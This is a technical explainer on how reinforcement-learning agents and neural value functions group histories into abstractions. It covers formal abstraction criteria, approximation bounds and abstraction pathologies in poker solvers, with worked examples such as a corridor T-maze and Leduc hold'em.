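# How neural value functions and policies group histories, and what can go wrong

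## Histories, value functions and groups

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, along with the next observation. One run of this exchange from start to finish is an episode. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it must learn from the rewards alone which of its actions helped.

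Everything the agent has observed and done up to now in an episode is its history:

h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

In a task of realistic size, almost no history occurs twice, so an agent that treated each one as unique could never reuse what it learned. It has to treat many histories alike, and much of what it can learn depends on which ones it groups together.

### Why the latest observation is often not enough

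In the simplest problems, the current observation reveals everything relevant about the environment, which is called the state. Such a problem is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In many other problems, the observation reveals only part of the state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. An image of a door could come from many places in the maze, and the best action may depend on the place. If it does, an agent that chooses actions from the latest observation alone will lose reward, so it needs to use the history.

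The history always suffices, because it contains all the information the agent has ever had, but it keeps growing. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) point out in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* that a practical agent has limited memory and limited computation per step. It therefore keeps a summary of the history and updates it from the last action and the new observation. One common summary is the last few observations, which loses anything older. Another is the internal state of a recurrent neural network. The network takes its previous internal state as an extra input at each step, so the state can in principle carry information from any point in the past.

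Any such summary groups histories, because histories with the same summary are treated the same way from then on. The mapping from histories to groups is a state abstraction. The thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that such a mapping can put the same observation in different groups, depending on what came before it.

A very coarse summary of a history can still be useful. In a toy example from Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service counter with room for one customer. Each arriving customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per time step and slow service costs nothing, but customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long service time. The agent's summary is a single bit that records whether a customer is present, so it omits the past service times that affect arrivals. The agent still learned to earn more than agents that always used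 slow service. The best policy is to always serve fast, which requires no memory of the last dozen customers.

### A corridor with a sign

A smaller task shows how grouping histories can go wrong. At the start of each episode, a sign shows an arrow, left or right, and a prize, 1 or 10. The agent walks down a corridor with blue or green walls to a junction, where it turns left or right. Turning the way the arrow pointed gives a reward equal to the prize, turning the other way gives 0, and either turn ends the episode. Arrow, prize and wall colour are independent, and both values of each are equally likely. The junction looks the same in every episode, so the agent has to remember the arrow. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories at the junction, with two actions each.

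This is a variant of the T-maze, a standard memory test from 2001. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses a hallway of length 10, with a reward of 4 for the correct turn and -0.1 for the wrong one. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) uses rewards of 1 or 0, which is closer to the rule here.

The most similar experiment is in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), where the first observation shows an irrelevant texture next to the cue. The networks learned by imitating an expert, not from rewards. With a two-way cue, the memory of every successful network held at least the necessary one bit of information throughout the corridor, and nothing after the junction. In the corridor, most held exactly one bit, but some held up to half a bit more than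 the task required.

### Policies and values

A policy π is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history. The usual yardstick for a policy is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In the corridor, γ is 1 because the walk always takes the same number of steps, so the agent doesn't need a reason to hurry.

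The value function V(h) is the expected return from history h if the agent follows its policy. Q(h, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Q* is the value under the best policy, and V*(h) is the highest Q* available at h. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, write the Bellman equation, which ties each value to the values one step later, directly over histories:

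Q*(h, a) = E[r | h, a] + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(h′, a′)]

Here h′ is the old history followed by the action a and the next observation, and the second expectation is over the possible next observations. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards.

In the corridor one can solve this backwards. Nothing follows the turn, so at the junction Q* is simply the payment:

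| Arrow | Prize | Walls | Q* of turning left | Q* of turning right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | 10 | blue | 10 | 0 |
| left | 10 | green | 10 | 0 |
| left | 1 | blue | 1 | 0 |
| left | 1 | green | 1 | 0 |
| right | 10 | blue | 0 | 10 |
| right | 10 | green | 0 | 10 |
| right | 1 | blue | 0 | 1 |
| right | 1 | green | 0 | 1 |

At the sign, the agent doesn't yet know the colour of the walls, so the equation averages over blue and green. With a prize of 10, both colours lead to 10, so the value at the sign is also 10. The best policy earns (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 on average over all episodes.

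If the agent ignores the wall colour, the eight rows merge into four pairs. The two rows in each pair have identical entries, so the agent still earns 5.5 with half as many numbers to learn. Wall colour is a distractor, meaning that it affects neither the reward nor the future of anything that affects the reward.

Ignoring the arrow is another matter. Each group then contains a left-arrow history and a right-arrow history, equally often, and the agent has to act the same way in both. Whichever way it turns, it is wrong half the time, and tossing a coin doesn't help. It expects 5 when the prize is 10 and 0.5 when the prize is 1, which averages to 2.75, exactly half of what it could have had. This is aliasing, giving the same representation to histories that call for different values or actions. More training can't repair it as long as the grouping stays fixed, because the information is gone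 before the agent computes any values. (Formal criteria exist for telling harmless merges from costly ones. One of them asks that all histories in a group have the same Q* for every action, which the wall-colour merge satisfies and the arrow merge doesn't.)

### How the agent learns the numbers

An agent doesn't know the rules of the corridor in advance, so it has to estimate Q* from experience. Q-learning, the best-known method, makes this correction after every step:

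Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + η [r + γ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)]

The step size η sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. The target, r + γ max Q(h′, a′), contains the agent's own estimate for the next step, and training towards such a target is called bootstrapping. Suppose all estimates start at 0, η is 0.5, and the agent sees a left arrow, a prize of 10 and blue walls. It turns left and receives 10, so the estimate for that turn rises to 5. The estimate for the last corridor cell is still 0. When the same episode occurs again, the target for that cell is 5, so its estimate rises to 2.5. Over repeated episodes, values spread back from the junction towards the sign. The agent can learn at every step without waiting for the episode to end, but the target keeps changing and has errors of its own, which also affects how a network groups histories.

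Q-learning needs no separate policy, since the agent can take whichever action has the highest estimate. Other methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to high returns. Returns vary a lot from episode to episode, so this learning signal is noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training two networks. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes these as an actor that updates the policy and a critic that evaluates it. If the critic predicts a return of 5 at the junction, the turn the agent makes there becomes more likely if it gets 10 and less likely if it gets 0. The two networks sometimes share their early layers. When they don't, one agent can group the same histories in two different ways.

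### Tables and networks

A tabular method stores a separate number for each history and action, which means 16 entries at the junction. Updating one entry does not change the others. According to the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this independence is why methods in the Q-learning family can converge to exactly the right values in a table. With shared parameters, an update for one state may shift the estimates for many others, which makes exact convergence difficult.

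Because the table's entries are independent, learning about one history doesn't help with any other. If the agent learns to turn left after a left arrow, a prize of 10 and blue walls, the table still has no information about the same sign with green walls. Wall colour alone only doubles the number of histories to learn. But with twenty more irrelevant two-valued details, such as whether the third lamp is on, there are over 8 million histories at the junction, and the agent will see almost none of them twice. A designer can make the table ignore the lamps, but has to know in advance that they don't matter.

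A function approximator, today usually a neural network, computes the values or actions for all histories from one shared set of adjustable parameters. The network's early part, the encoder φ, turns a history h into an internal vector z = φ(h), and its later part computes values or action probabilities from z. Echchahed and Castro use the example of a self-driving car, whose cameras record the colour of the buildings along with the traffic lights and the pedestrians. A good encoder would keep the information about the traffic lights and discard the colour of the buildings.

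### Hard and soft groups

A hard partition puts each history in exactly one group and stores one number for each combination of group and action. According to *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), computing values in a table of grouped states is exactly equivalent to a form of function approximation in which one repeatedly fits a function that has to be constant within each group.

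In a soft partition a history can belong to several groups by degree. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, gave each state s a probability P(x|s) of belonging to group x and computed its value as a weighted average:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ P(x|s) Q(x, a)

A state that belongs 70% to a group worth 10 and 30% to a group worth 0 gets the value 7. They proved that Q-learning converges with such a scheme if the membership probabilities stay fixed and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. However, unlike with a full table, the values it converges to depend on how often the agent visits each state. In the corridor, for example, if the grouping leaves out the arrow, the entry for "prize 10, turn left" settles at 5, because half the signs point left. If 80% of the signs in training had pointed left, it would settle at 8.

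Singh and his co-authors also adjusted the memberships during learning to reduce the violation of the Bellman equation. A person still chose the number of groups, but no longer decided what went into them. On randomly generated problems with 20 states, the error fell as the memberships adapted, and the final error was lower with more groups.

A neural network has no membership probabilities. What it has is influence. Suppose a training step corrects an error δ at history h₁. The estimate at another history h₂ then moves by approximately

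ΔQ(h₂) ≈ η δ ∇Q(h₁) · ∇Q(h₂)

where ∇Q is the gradient, the list of how strongly each parameter affects the output at that history. This effect of one history's update on another's output is interference, and the inner product of the two gradients measures it. In a hard partition the product is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. In a network it can take any value, including negative ones.

A model much simpler than a network makes this concrete. Code the three features as +1 or −1 (left, 10 and blue are +1) and estimate the value of turning left at the junction as

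w₀ + w₁·arrow + w₂·prize + w₃·walls

The inner product of two histories is then 4 if they are identical, 2 if they differ in one feature, 0 if they differ in two and −2 if they differ in all three. So a step that raises the estimate for "left, 10, blue" by 1 also raises the estimate for "left, 10, green" by 0.5, which is helpful. But it raises the estimate for "right, 10, blue" by 0.5 too, which is a mistake because turning left there gives no reward, and later updates have to undo it.

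With enough training on all eight histories, the weights reach 2.75, 2.75, 2.25 and 0, the values that minimise the average squared error. Four weights can't represent the fact that the prize only counts if the arrow points the right way, so every estimate is off by 2.25. Fitting the same model to right turns and comparing the two estimates still gives the correct turn every time. A neural network can do better because its inner layers can combine arrow and prize. Its gradients also change as its parameters change, so the histories that influence each other can change during training, whereas in the simple model they stay the same.

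### What "implicit" means

The last weight in the simple model, the one for the walls, ends at 0. The model then gives blue and green corridors the same value, as a table would if its designer had merged them by hand. Here the merge is a side effect of training, which only reduced errors in predicted reward.

A neural network groups histories implicitly, in that no step of its training outputs a list of groups. Ni and colleagues note that training the whole network to predict values can, as a by-product, produce an encoder that separates histories wherever their Q* differs, provided the network's predictions reach the optimal values. In a real network, the treatment of wall colour rarely depends on a single weight. It is spread over thousands of parameters, and the internal vectors for a blue and a green corridor will usually be close but not equal. Testing whether the network treats the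 two alike therefore requires choosing a measure of closeness.

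## Deciding which differences between histories can be ignored

In the corridor, an agent can ignore the wall colour without losing any reward, but it loses half the reward if it ignores the arrow. Telling such cases apart in general requires a criterion that histories must meet before they can share a group. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five criteria for grouping states, based on earlier methods. Ni and colleagues work with histories and include a stricter criterion that is not among the five.

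The four most important criteria here differ in what one must be able to work out from a history's group alone: the next observation, the next group, the value of every action, or only the best action.

### The four criteria

Write φ(h) for the group of history h. A grouping is observation-predictive if any two histories h₁ and h₂ in the same group satisfy, for every action a,

E[r | h₁, a] = E[r | h₂, a] and P(o′ | h₁, a) = P(o′ | h₂, a)

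Histories in the same group must have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next observation o′. The old group, the action and the new observation must also together determine the new group. A recurrent network always meets this second condition, because it computes its new internal state from the old state, the action and the new observation. A transformer might not, because it can use the whole history at every step.

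Model-irrelevance keeps the condition on rewards, but replaces the next observation with the next group, z′ = φ(h′):

E[r | h₁, a] = E[r | h₂, a] and P(z′ | h₁, a) = P(z′ | h₂, a)

The group no longer has to predict details that the grouping ignores. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) combines the two conditions into one. Taking a step in the environment and then looking up the group must give the same result as looking up the group first and then taking the step in the reduced model. The condition on the next group is not enough by itself, because putting every history into a single group satisfies it.

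Many papers use the name bisimulation for model-irrelevance. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) treats the two as identical, while *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that model-irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the other way round. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, notes that some definitions require the whole distribution of the reward to match and others only its average. A guaranteed reward of 5 and a coin toss between 0 and 10 have the same average but different distributions. The average is enough for an agent that maximises its expected return.

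Q*-irrelevance drops the model altogether and compares only the values. Histories in the same group must satisfy, for every action a,

Q*(h₁, a) = Q*(h₂, a)

Policy-irrelevance is the loosest of the four. It requires only that some single action a is best in every history of the group:

Q*(h, a) = V*(h) for every h in the group

Of the other two criteria of Li, Walsh and Littman, one requires equal action values under every policy, not just the best one, which puts it between model-irrelevance and Q*-irrelevance. The other requires the same best action with the same value, but lets the values of worse actions differ, which puts it between Q*-irrelevance and policy-irrelevance.

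### How many groups the corridor needs

Any given cell of the corridor, where the agent can only walk on, has eight possible histories, just as the junction does. The smallest number of groups that each criterion allows is:

| Criterion | Halfway down the corridor | At the junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation-predictive | 8 | 4 |
| Model-irrelevance | 4 | 4 |
| Q*-irrelevance | 2 | 4 |
| Policy-irrelevance | 1 | 2 |

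At the junction, the best turn depends only on the arrow, so the policy needs two groups of histories. Q* also depends on the prize, so it needs four. The wall colour matters only under the observation-predictive criterion, and only in the corridor, where it predicts the colour the agent will see at the next step.

The entry for Q*-irrelevance in the corridor is less obvious. Halfway down, walking on is worth 10 or 1, and the arrow's direction doesn't affect which, so the criterion allows the agent to merge the two arrows there. Merging them is harmless if the encoder rereads the whole history at the junction. But a recurrent encoder can't recover an arrow that its internal state has lost, so it has to keep the arrow in the corridor to satisfy Q*-irrelevance at the junction. Model-irrelevance requires this directly, because left-arrow and right-arrow histories lead to different groups at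 the junction and so must already be in different groups before it.

Q*-irrelevance and model-irrelevance can also give different results when no memory is involved. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and only one action is available. After one history, the action gives a reward of 9 and ends the episode. After another, it gives no reward, and the next action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Both histories have a value of 9, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, so they can be merged under Q*-irrelevance. They can't be merged under model-irrelevance, because their immediate rewards are 9 and 0.

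Hutter gives an example of the same kind in which the process never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, two of its four states have a value of 4.74 and the other two have a value of 5.26. One of the lower-value states gives no reward and always leads to a higher-value state. The other gives a reward of about 0.24 but leads to a higher-value state only half the time. If the agent merges these two lower-value states, no single set of transition probabilities is correct for both. Yet a reduced model that averages over the members of each group still yields the correct values. Hutter proved this for any environment and any way of weighting the average, as long as Q* is the same throughout each group. An agent can therefore plan correctly even when its model makes wrong predictions about which group comes next.

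All four criteria forbid merging histories that differ in the relevant respect, but none requires merging histories that agree in it. A table with a separate entry for each history satisfies all four. So a network with perfect values may still keep the wall colour in its internal vector. Which histories trained networks merge is an empirical question.

### Why strict criteria imply looser ones

Ni and colleagues prove that every observation-predictive grouping satisfies model-irrelevance, and that every grouping that satisfies model-irrelevance satisfies Q*-irrelevance. The reverse can fail in both cases, as it does in the corridor. Q*-irrelevance implies policy-irrelevance, because histories with the same action values have the same best action.

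The old group and the action determine the probabilities of the next observation, and that observation then determines the new group. So the old group and the action also determine the probabilities of the new group.

The step from model-irrelevance to Q* works backwards from the end. With no steps left, every history is worth 0. Now suppose that with k steps left, all histories in a group have the same action values, Qₖ(z, a). With one more step,

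Qₖ₊₁(h, a) = E[r | h, a] + γ Σ over z′ of P(z′ | h, a) · max over a′ of Qₖ(z′, a′)

By model-irrelevance, the expected reward and the probabilities P(z′ | h, a) are the same for every history in the group, so Qₖ₊₁ is the same too. Repeating this step up to the length of the episode, or indefinitely if γ is below 1, shows that Q* is also the same for every history in the group.

Ni and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a network's values equal Q* and its internal vector determines the probabilities of the next internal vector, then the vector determines the expected reward as well. The proof rearranges the Bellman equation:

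E[r | h, a] = Q(z, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) | z, a]

Both terms on the right depend on the history only through z, so the expected reward does too. In the example with prizes of 9 and 10, Q*-irrelevance alone allows the merge. The merge fails once the group must also predict the next group, because one history leads to the end of the episode and the other to a history worth 10, and those two can't share a group. A designer who wants model-irrelevance can therefore train a network to predict values and its own next internal vector, without training it to predict rewards separately.

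### Variables that never reach the reward

Checking these criteria history by history is hopeless in a large task. It is much easier when the state consists of separate variables and some of them are distractors, like the wall colour. Let x stand for the relevant variables and y for the rest. The condition, which Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, uses in a more general form for subtasks, is that the transition probabilities split into two factors and the reward depends only on x:

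P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a) · P(y′ | x, y, a)

R(x, y, a) = R(x, a)

Grouping states by x then satisfies model-irrelevance. States in the same group have the same rewards by assumption. Summing the first formula over all values of y′ gives the probability of the next group. The second factor sums to 1, leaving P(x′ | x, a), which doesn't depend on y. By the argument above, Q* doesn't depend on y either.

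The condition allows y to depend on x but does not allow x to depend on y. For example, a log file that records everything a robot does depends on the relevant variables and on the robot's actions, but the robot can still ignore it if nothing that matters for its task ever depends on the log.

*Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) describes how to find the relevant variables by working backwards from the reward. The procedure collects the variables that influence the reward, then the variables that influence those, and continues until it finds no new ones. In the corridor, it collects the arrow, the prize and the agent's position, but not the wall colour.

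An agent can sometimes ignore things it is able to change. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* gives an example in which an agent moves through a grid and has two further actions, available everywhere. One adds 1 to a counter and reduces the reward by 1. The other adds 1 to a colour number and reduces the reward by 1 plus the current colour number. Neither number affects anything else. The agent has full control over the counter but can ignore it completely, because the counter satisfies the factored condition.

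The colour number changes the reward for one action, so Q* depends on it. But that action is never worth taking, so neither the best action nor its value depends on the colour number. If the colour number and the counter can each take d values, the number of states in the full task is proportional to d². Grouping by Q* reduces this to a number proportional to d, and grouping by the best action and its value removes the dependence on d.

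Some variables that the agent can't influence still change its reward. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers the case where the reward is a sum of two parts, one of which depends only on such variables. The value then also splits into two parts, and the agent's choices affect only one of them, so the best policy for that part is also best for the whole task. Suppose either turn gave a bonus of 3 in green corridors. Q* would then depend on the wall colour and would need eight groups at the junction, but the policy would still need only two.

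Relevance can also change during an episode. In Dietterich's taxi task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid fetches a passenger from one of four places and delivers them to another. While the taxi is on its way to the passenger, the destination doesn't affect where it should drive, but it does affect the value, because a longer trip brings a larger total penalty. Dietterich splits the task into subtasks, each with its own list of relevant variables, which reduces the number of stored values from 3,000 in ordinary Q-learning to 632.

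A designer who tests variables one at a time has to check for duplicates. If a second sign repeated the arrow, the agent could ignore either sign but not both. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) makes this point about policy-irrelevance, and it also holds for Q*.

### When the best policy fits the groups but the agent can't learn it

If a single action is best throughout each group of histories, the best policy needs no further distinctions. But Jong and Stone show that an agent that groups histories this way may not find that policy.

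Their example has four states, described by two variables X and Y that are each 0 or 1, and two actions, here called A and B. Episodes that start at X = 0 last two steps, and there is no discounting.

| State | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X = 0, either value of Y | pays 0, leads to the good state | pays 1, leads to the poor state |
| X = 1, good state | pays 3, ends the episode | pays 3, ends the episode |
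| X = 1, poor state | pays 0, ends the episode | pays 1, ends the episode |

The good and poor states differ only in Y. At X = 0, action A is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and action B is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so A is better. At X = 1, action B is best in both states (tied with A in the good state). The best policy therefore takes A at X = 0 and B at X = 1, regardless of Y.

If the agent ignores Y while it learns, the good and poor states become one group with a single value v between 1 and 3. At X = 0, the agent estimates 0 + v for action A and 1 + v for action B, so it chooses B whatever v is, and earns 2 instead of 3. More experience doesn't help, because the agent's values can no longer reflect that A leads to the good state, even though the agent could easily carry out the policy it needs.

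A small change to the corridor has the same effect. Suppose the agent starts by choosing between two corridors. One has a prize of 10, and the other has a prize of 1 and a coin worth 2 at the entrance. At the junction, the best turn still depends only on the arrow, so policy-irrelevance allows the agent to ignore the size of the prize there. But then both corridors seem to lead to equally valuable junctions, so the agent chooses the corridor with the coin and earns 3 instead of 10.

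Hutter gives a two-state counterexample in which an agent that merges the states can choose an action that is worse in both. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β gives a reward of 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to each state half the time. In the simplest version, only the immediate reward counts, so α is strictly better in both states. Suppose the agent merges the states and judges each action by its average reward while it keeps using that action. With α it is always in state 0 and receives 1/6. With β it is in each state half the time and receives 1/4 on average, so it picks β. The comparison fails because the agent tries the two actions in different mixtures of states.

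In all three examples, the ignored variable doesn't affect what the agent should do next, but is affected by an earlier action. The bonus for green walls was harmless because nothing the agent does changes the colour of the walls.

Walsh and colleagues restate what the 2006 paper proved about these guarantees:

| Histories or states in a group share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
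| --- | --- | --- |
| rewards and next groups | finds a best policy | converges to a best policy |
| Q* for every action | finds a best policy | converges to a best policy |
| the best action and its value | finds a best policy | may not converge unless the agent explores by a fixed policy, but its greedy choices are still best |
| only the best action | can fail | can settle on a worse policy |

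These results concern methods that estimate values. Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search directly for a good policy may still work with the loosest grouping, since they can still represent the best policy.

Jong and Stone still use policy-irrelevance, but they confine each grouping to an option, a multi-step action with its own internal policy. The agent ignores the irrelevant variables only while following an option. Otherwise it uses the full state, and it learns the value of choosing an option as it would for any other action. If the grouping is harmful in some states, the agent learns not to choose the option there. An option also ends with probability 0.01 at every step, so the agent can't get stuck in a bad one.

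### When the values agree only roughly

In a realistic task, hardly any two histories have exactly the same Q*. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow a tolerance ε. States may share a group if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent solves the reduced task and applies the resulting policy to the real one. With rewards between 0 and 1, its loss from any state is at most

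V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Hutter had proved the same bound for histories two years earlier, without assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process.

The square in the denominator comes from two sums over time. Averaging within a group can introduce an error of up to ε at each step. Over all future steps this adds up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), which limits how far the reduced task's values can be from the true ones. The agent may overrate a bad action and underrate the best one, each by up to this amount, so a single wrong choice reduces value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can make a wrong choice at every step, and summing these discounted losses adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

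With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε, and no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. At ε = 0.05, or 0.5% of the largest possible value, the bound reaches 10 and becomes uninformative. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and the bound becomes uninformative at ε = 0.005, which is only 0.005% of that value. A neural network will rarely estimate values so precisely.

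Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for approximate model-irrelevance, where ε limits the differences in rewards and in the probabilities of reaching each group. It is much weaker because small differences in many probabilities can add up:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε (1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

Here N is the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.00006.

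The loss can be small even when the bound is large. In the original corridor, merging the two prizes at the junction puts values of 10 and 1 in the same group, a difference of 9, and the agent still turns the right way every time. Abel and colleagues found a similar gap between bound and loss in experiments with γ = 0.95, where the bound is 800ε and the largest possible value is 20. On a version of the taxi task, tolerances ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of groups without any loss, although the bound at 0.02 is already 16. Beyond 0.025, further merging reduced reward. Abel and colleagues attributed this to the taxi earning nothing once it lacks the information it needs to complete a delivery.

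On a randomly generated task with 100 states, by contrast, no two states had identical Q*, so exact grouping did not reduce the number of states. As the tolerance grew, the number of groups and the quality of the policy both declined gradually, because such a task has many policies that are nearly as good as the best one. In all these experiments, the authors solved the full task first and formed the groups from the known values of Q*, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have.

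## Choosing between groups fixed in advance and groups learned in training

Without a solved task to work from, a designer who fixes the groups before training has to guess which histories are alike. The agent can instead form the groups while it learns. The clearest comparison comes from poker, because researchers have tried both approaches on the same games.

### Information sets and regret

The full history of a poker game includes the opponent's cards, which a player can't see. All full histories that look the same to a player form an information set, so a player with two kings has to act the same way whatever the opponent holds. An information set therefore corresponds to one history in the sense used so far. The rules of the game impose this grouping, and a program then has to decide which information sets to merge.

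*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 10¹⁴ information sets for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules set the size of each bet. Flop hold'em, a shorter version that ends after the second round of betting, has more than a billion.

Poker also has an opponent who can adapt, so researchers aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its best counter-strategy than an equilibrium strategy would lose to its own.

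Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) approximates an equilibrium by playing a game against itself over many iterations. For each action a at each information set I, it keeps a running total called the regret:

R(I, a) = Σₜ [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)]

Here vₜ(I, a) is the expected payoff of taking action a in iteration t, and vₜ(I) is the expected payoff of following the current strategy. Both are called "counterfactual" because they are weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game to I if the player always tried to reach it. A positive regret means that the player would have done better by taking that action more often.

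In the next iteration, the program uses regret matching, which picks each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. If raising has a regret of 6, calling 2 and folding −3, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. The strategy may keep changing, but in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average strategy over all iterations converges to an equilibrium.

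### Clustering hands before solving the game

Tabular CFR stores a regret for every action at every information set, which takes too much memory in a large game. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to build a smaller game, solve it, and translate the solution back to the original.

To build the smaller game, a program first describes each hand by a few numbers. One is the expected hand strength, the probability of winning against a random opposing hand. Another is how much that probability could change as more cards appear, which separates a mediocre pair from a hand that will become either worthless or very strong. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill and colleagues, 2015) reports that programs of the time used eight to ten such statistics.

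A clustering algorithm, often k-means, then sorts the hands into groups. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each hand to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its hands, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The designer chooses k to suit the available memory. Tabular CFR solves the resulting game, and during play the program looks up its hand's group and follows that group's strategy.

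A program can merge some hands without losing any strategic information. For example, two flushes that differ only in suit are strategically the same, so the program can treat them as one hand. Sandholm reports that this lossless merging made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a test game with 3.1 billion positions. In larger games, lossless merging leaves too many groups, so the program also has to merge hands that are only similar.

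A more refined method describes a hand by its probabilities of moving to each group in the next betting round. This resembles model-irrelevance.

Many programs also drop information about earlier rounds so that they can use finer groups for the current one. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2026) worked out the finest grouping that the mainstream methods could reach while discarding earlier rounds, and found that a grouping that kept the earlier rounds consistently outperformed it. They also name DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, which all beat top professionals, as programs that relied on clustering by future potential.

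Bets need grouping too when players can choose their size, because an opponent's bet is part of the history. The reduced game usually contains only a few bet sizes, and the program has to round any other bet to one of these. Sandholm and a co-author proposed rounding a bet x, which lies between the allowed sizes A and B, down to A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

with all bets measured in multiples of the pot. Suppose the allowed bets are 1 and 19, and the opponent bets 10. The formula rounds down only 9% of the time, whereas rounding in proportion to distance would do so half the time. Rounding remained a significant weakness, according to Sandholm, because even the best programs were highly exploitable by opponents who chose awkward bet sizes.

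### When finer groups lead to worse play

Ideally, two hands would share a group if an equilibrium strategy played them the same way. But the procedure's purpose is to find that equilibrium, which creates what Brown and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem.

Even knowing the equilibrium might not be enough to choose good groups. Optimal play never reaches some parts of a game, but those parts matter because a player can punish an opponent's mistakes there. Waugh and colleagues point out that groups tailored to the equilibrium can fail to distinguish histories in these parts. The solver then cannot punish the mistakes and may end up with a poor strategy.

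A different problem arises when a designer uses more memory to make the groups finer. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009), using Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher card wins.

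They solved reduced versions of the game in which one or both players could not tell certain cards apart, then measured how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game. In the table, a reduced view of the shared card shows only whether it matches the player's own card.

| First player's view of the private card | Opponent's view in the reduced game | Exploitability (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
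| --- | --- | --- |
| jack, queen and king all distinct | the same | 359.9 |
| king or not king | the same | 272.2 |
| no distinction | the same | 755.8 |
| jack, queen and king all distinct | full information | 55.2 |
| king or not king | full information | 69.0 |
| no distinction | full information | 219.3 |
| full information | jack, queen and king all distinct | 491.0 |

The resulting strategy was more exploitable when both players could tell a jack from a queen than when neither could. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game had an exploitability of 357.7, so the result wasn't due only to which equilibrium the solver found.

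A small game from the same paper shows how this can happen. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the entries are the row player's winnings:

| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a reduced version of the game contains only B and c. The row player has to choose B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. If A is added to the reduced game, the solver picks it, because A wins 8 against c and B wins 5. But a real opponent can answer A with d, and then the row player wins nothing. Adding A was harmful because the solver used it to exploit an opponent who could only play c, and the real opponent doesn't have that limitation.

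Giving the modelled opponent more options can also make the resulting strategy worse. If the column player has only a and b, every strategy that plays B at least 5/8 of the time is optimal for the row player. Each of these strategies guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game, and they include the true equilibrium, which plays B 8/9 of the time and guarantees 5.33. With c added, the only optimal strategy plays B 6/11 of the time and guarantees 3.27 in the full game.

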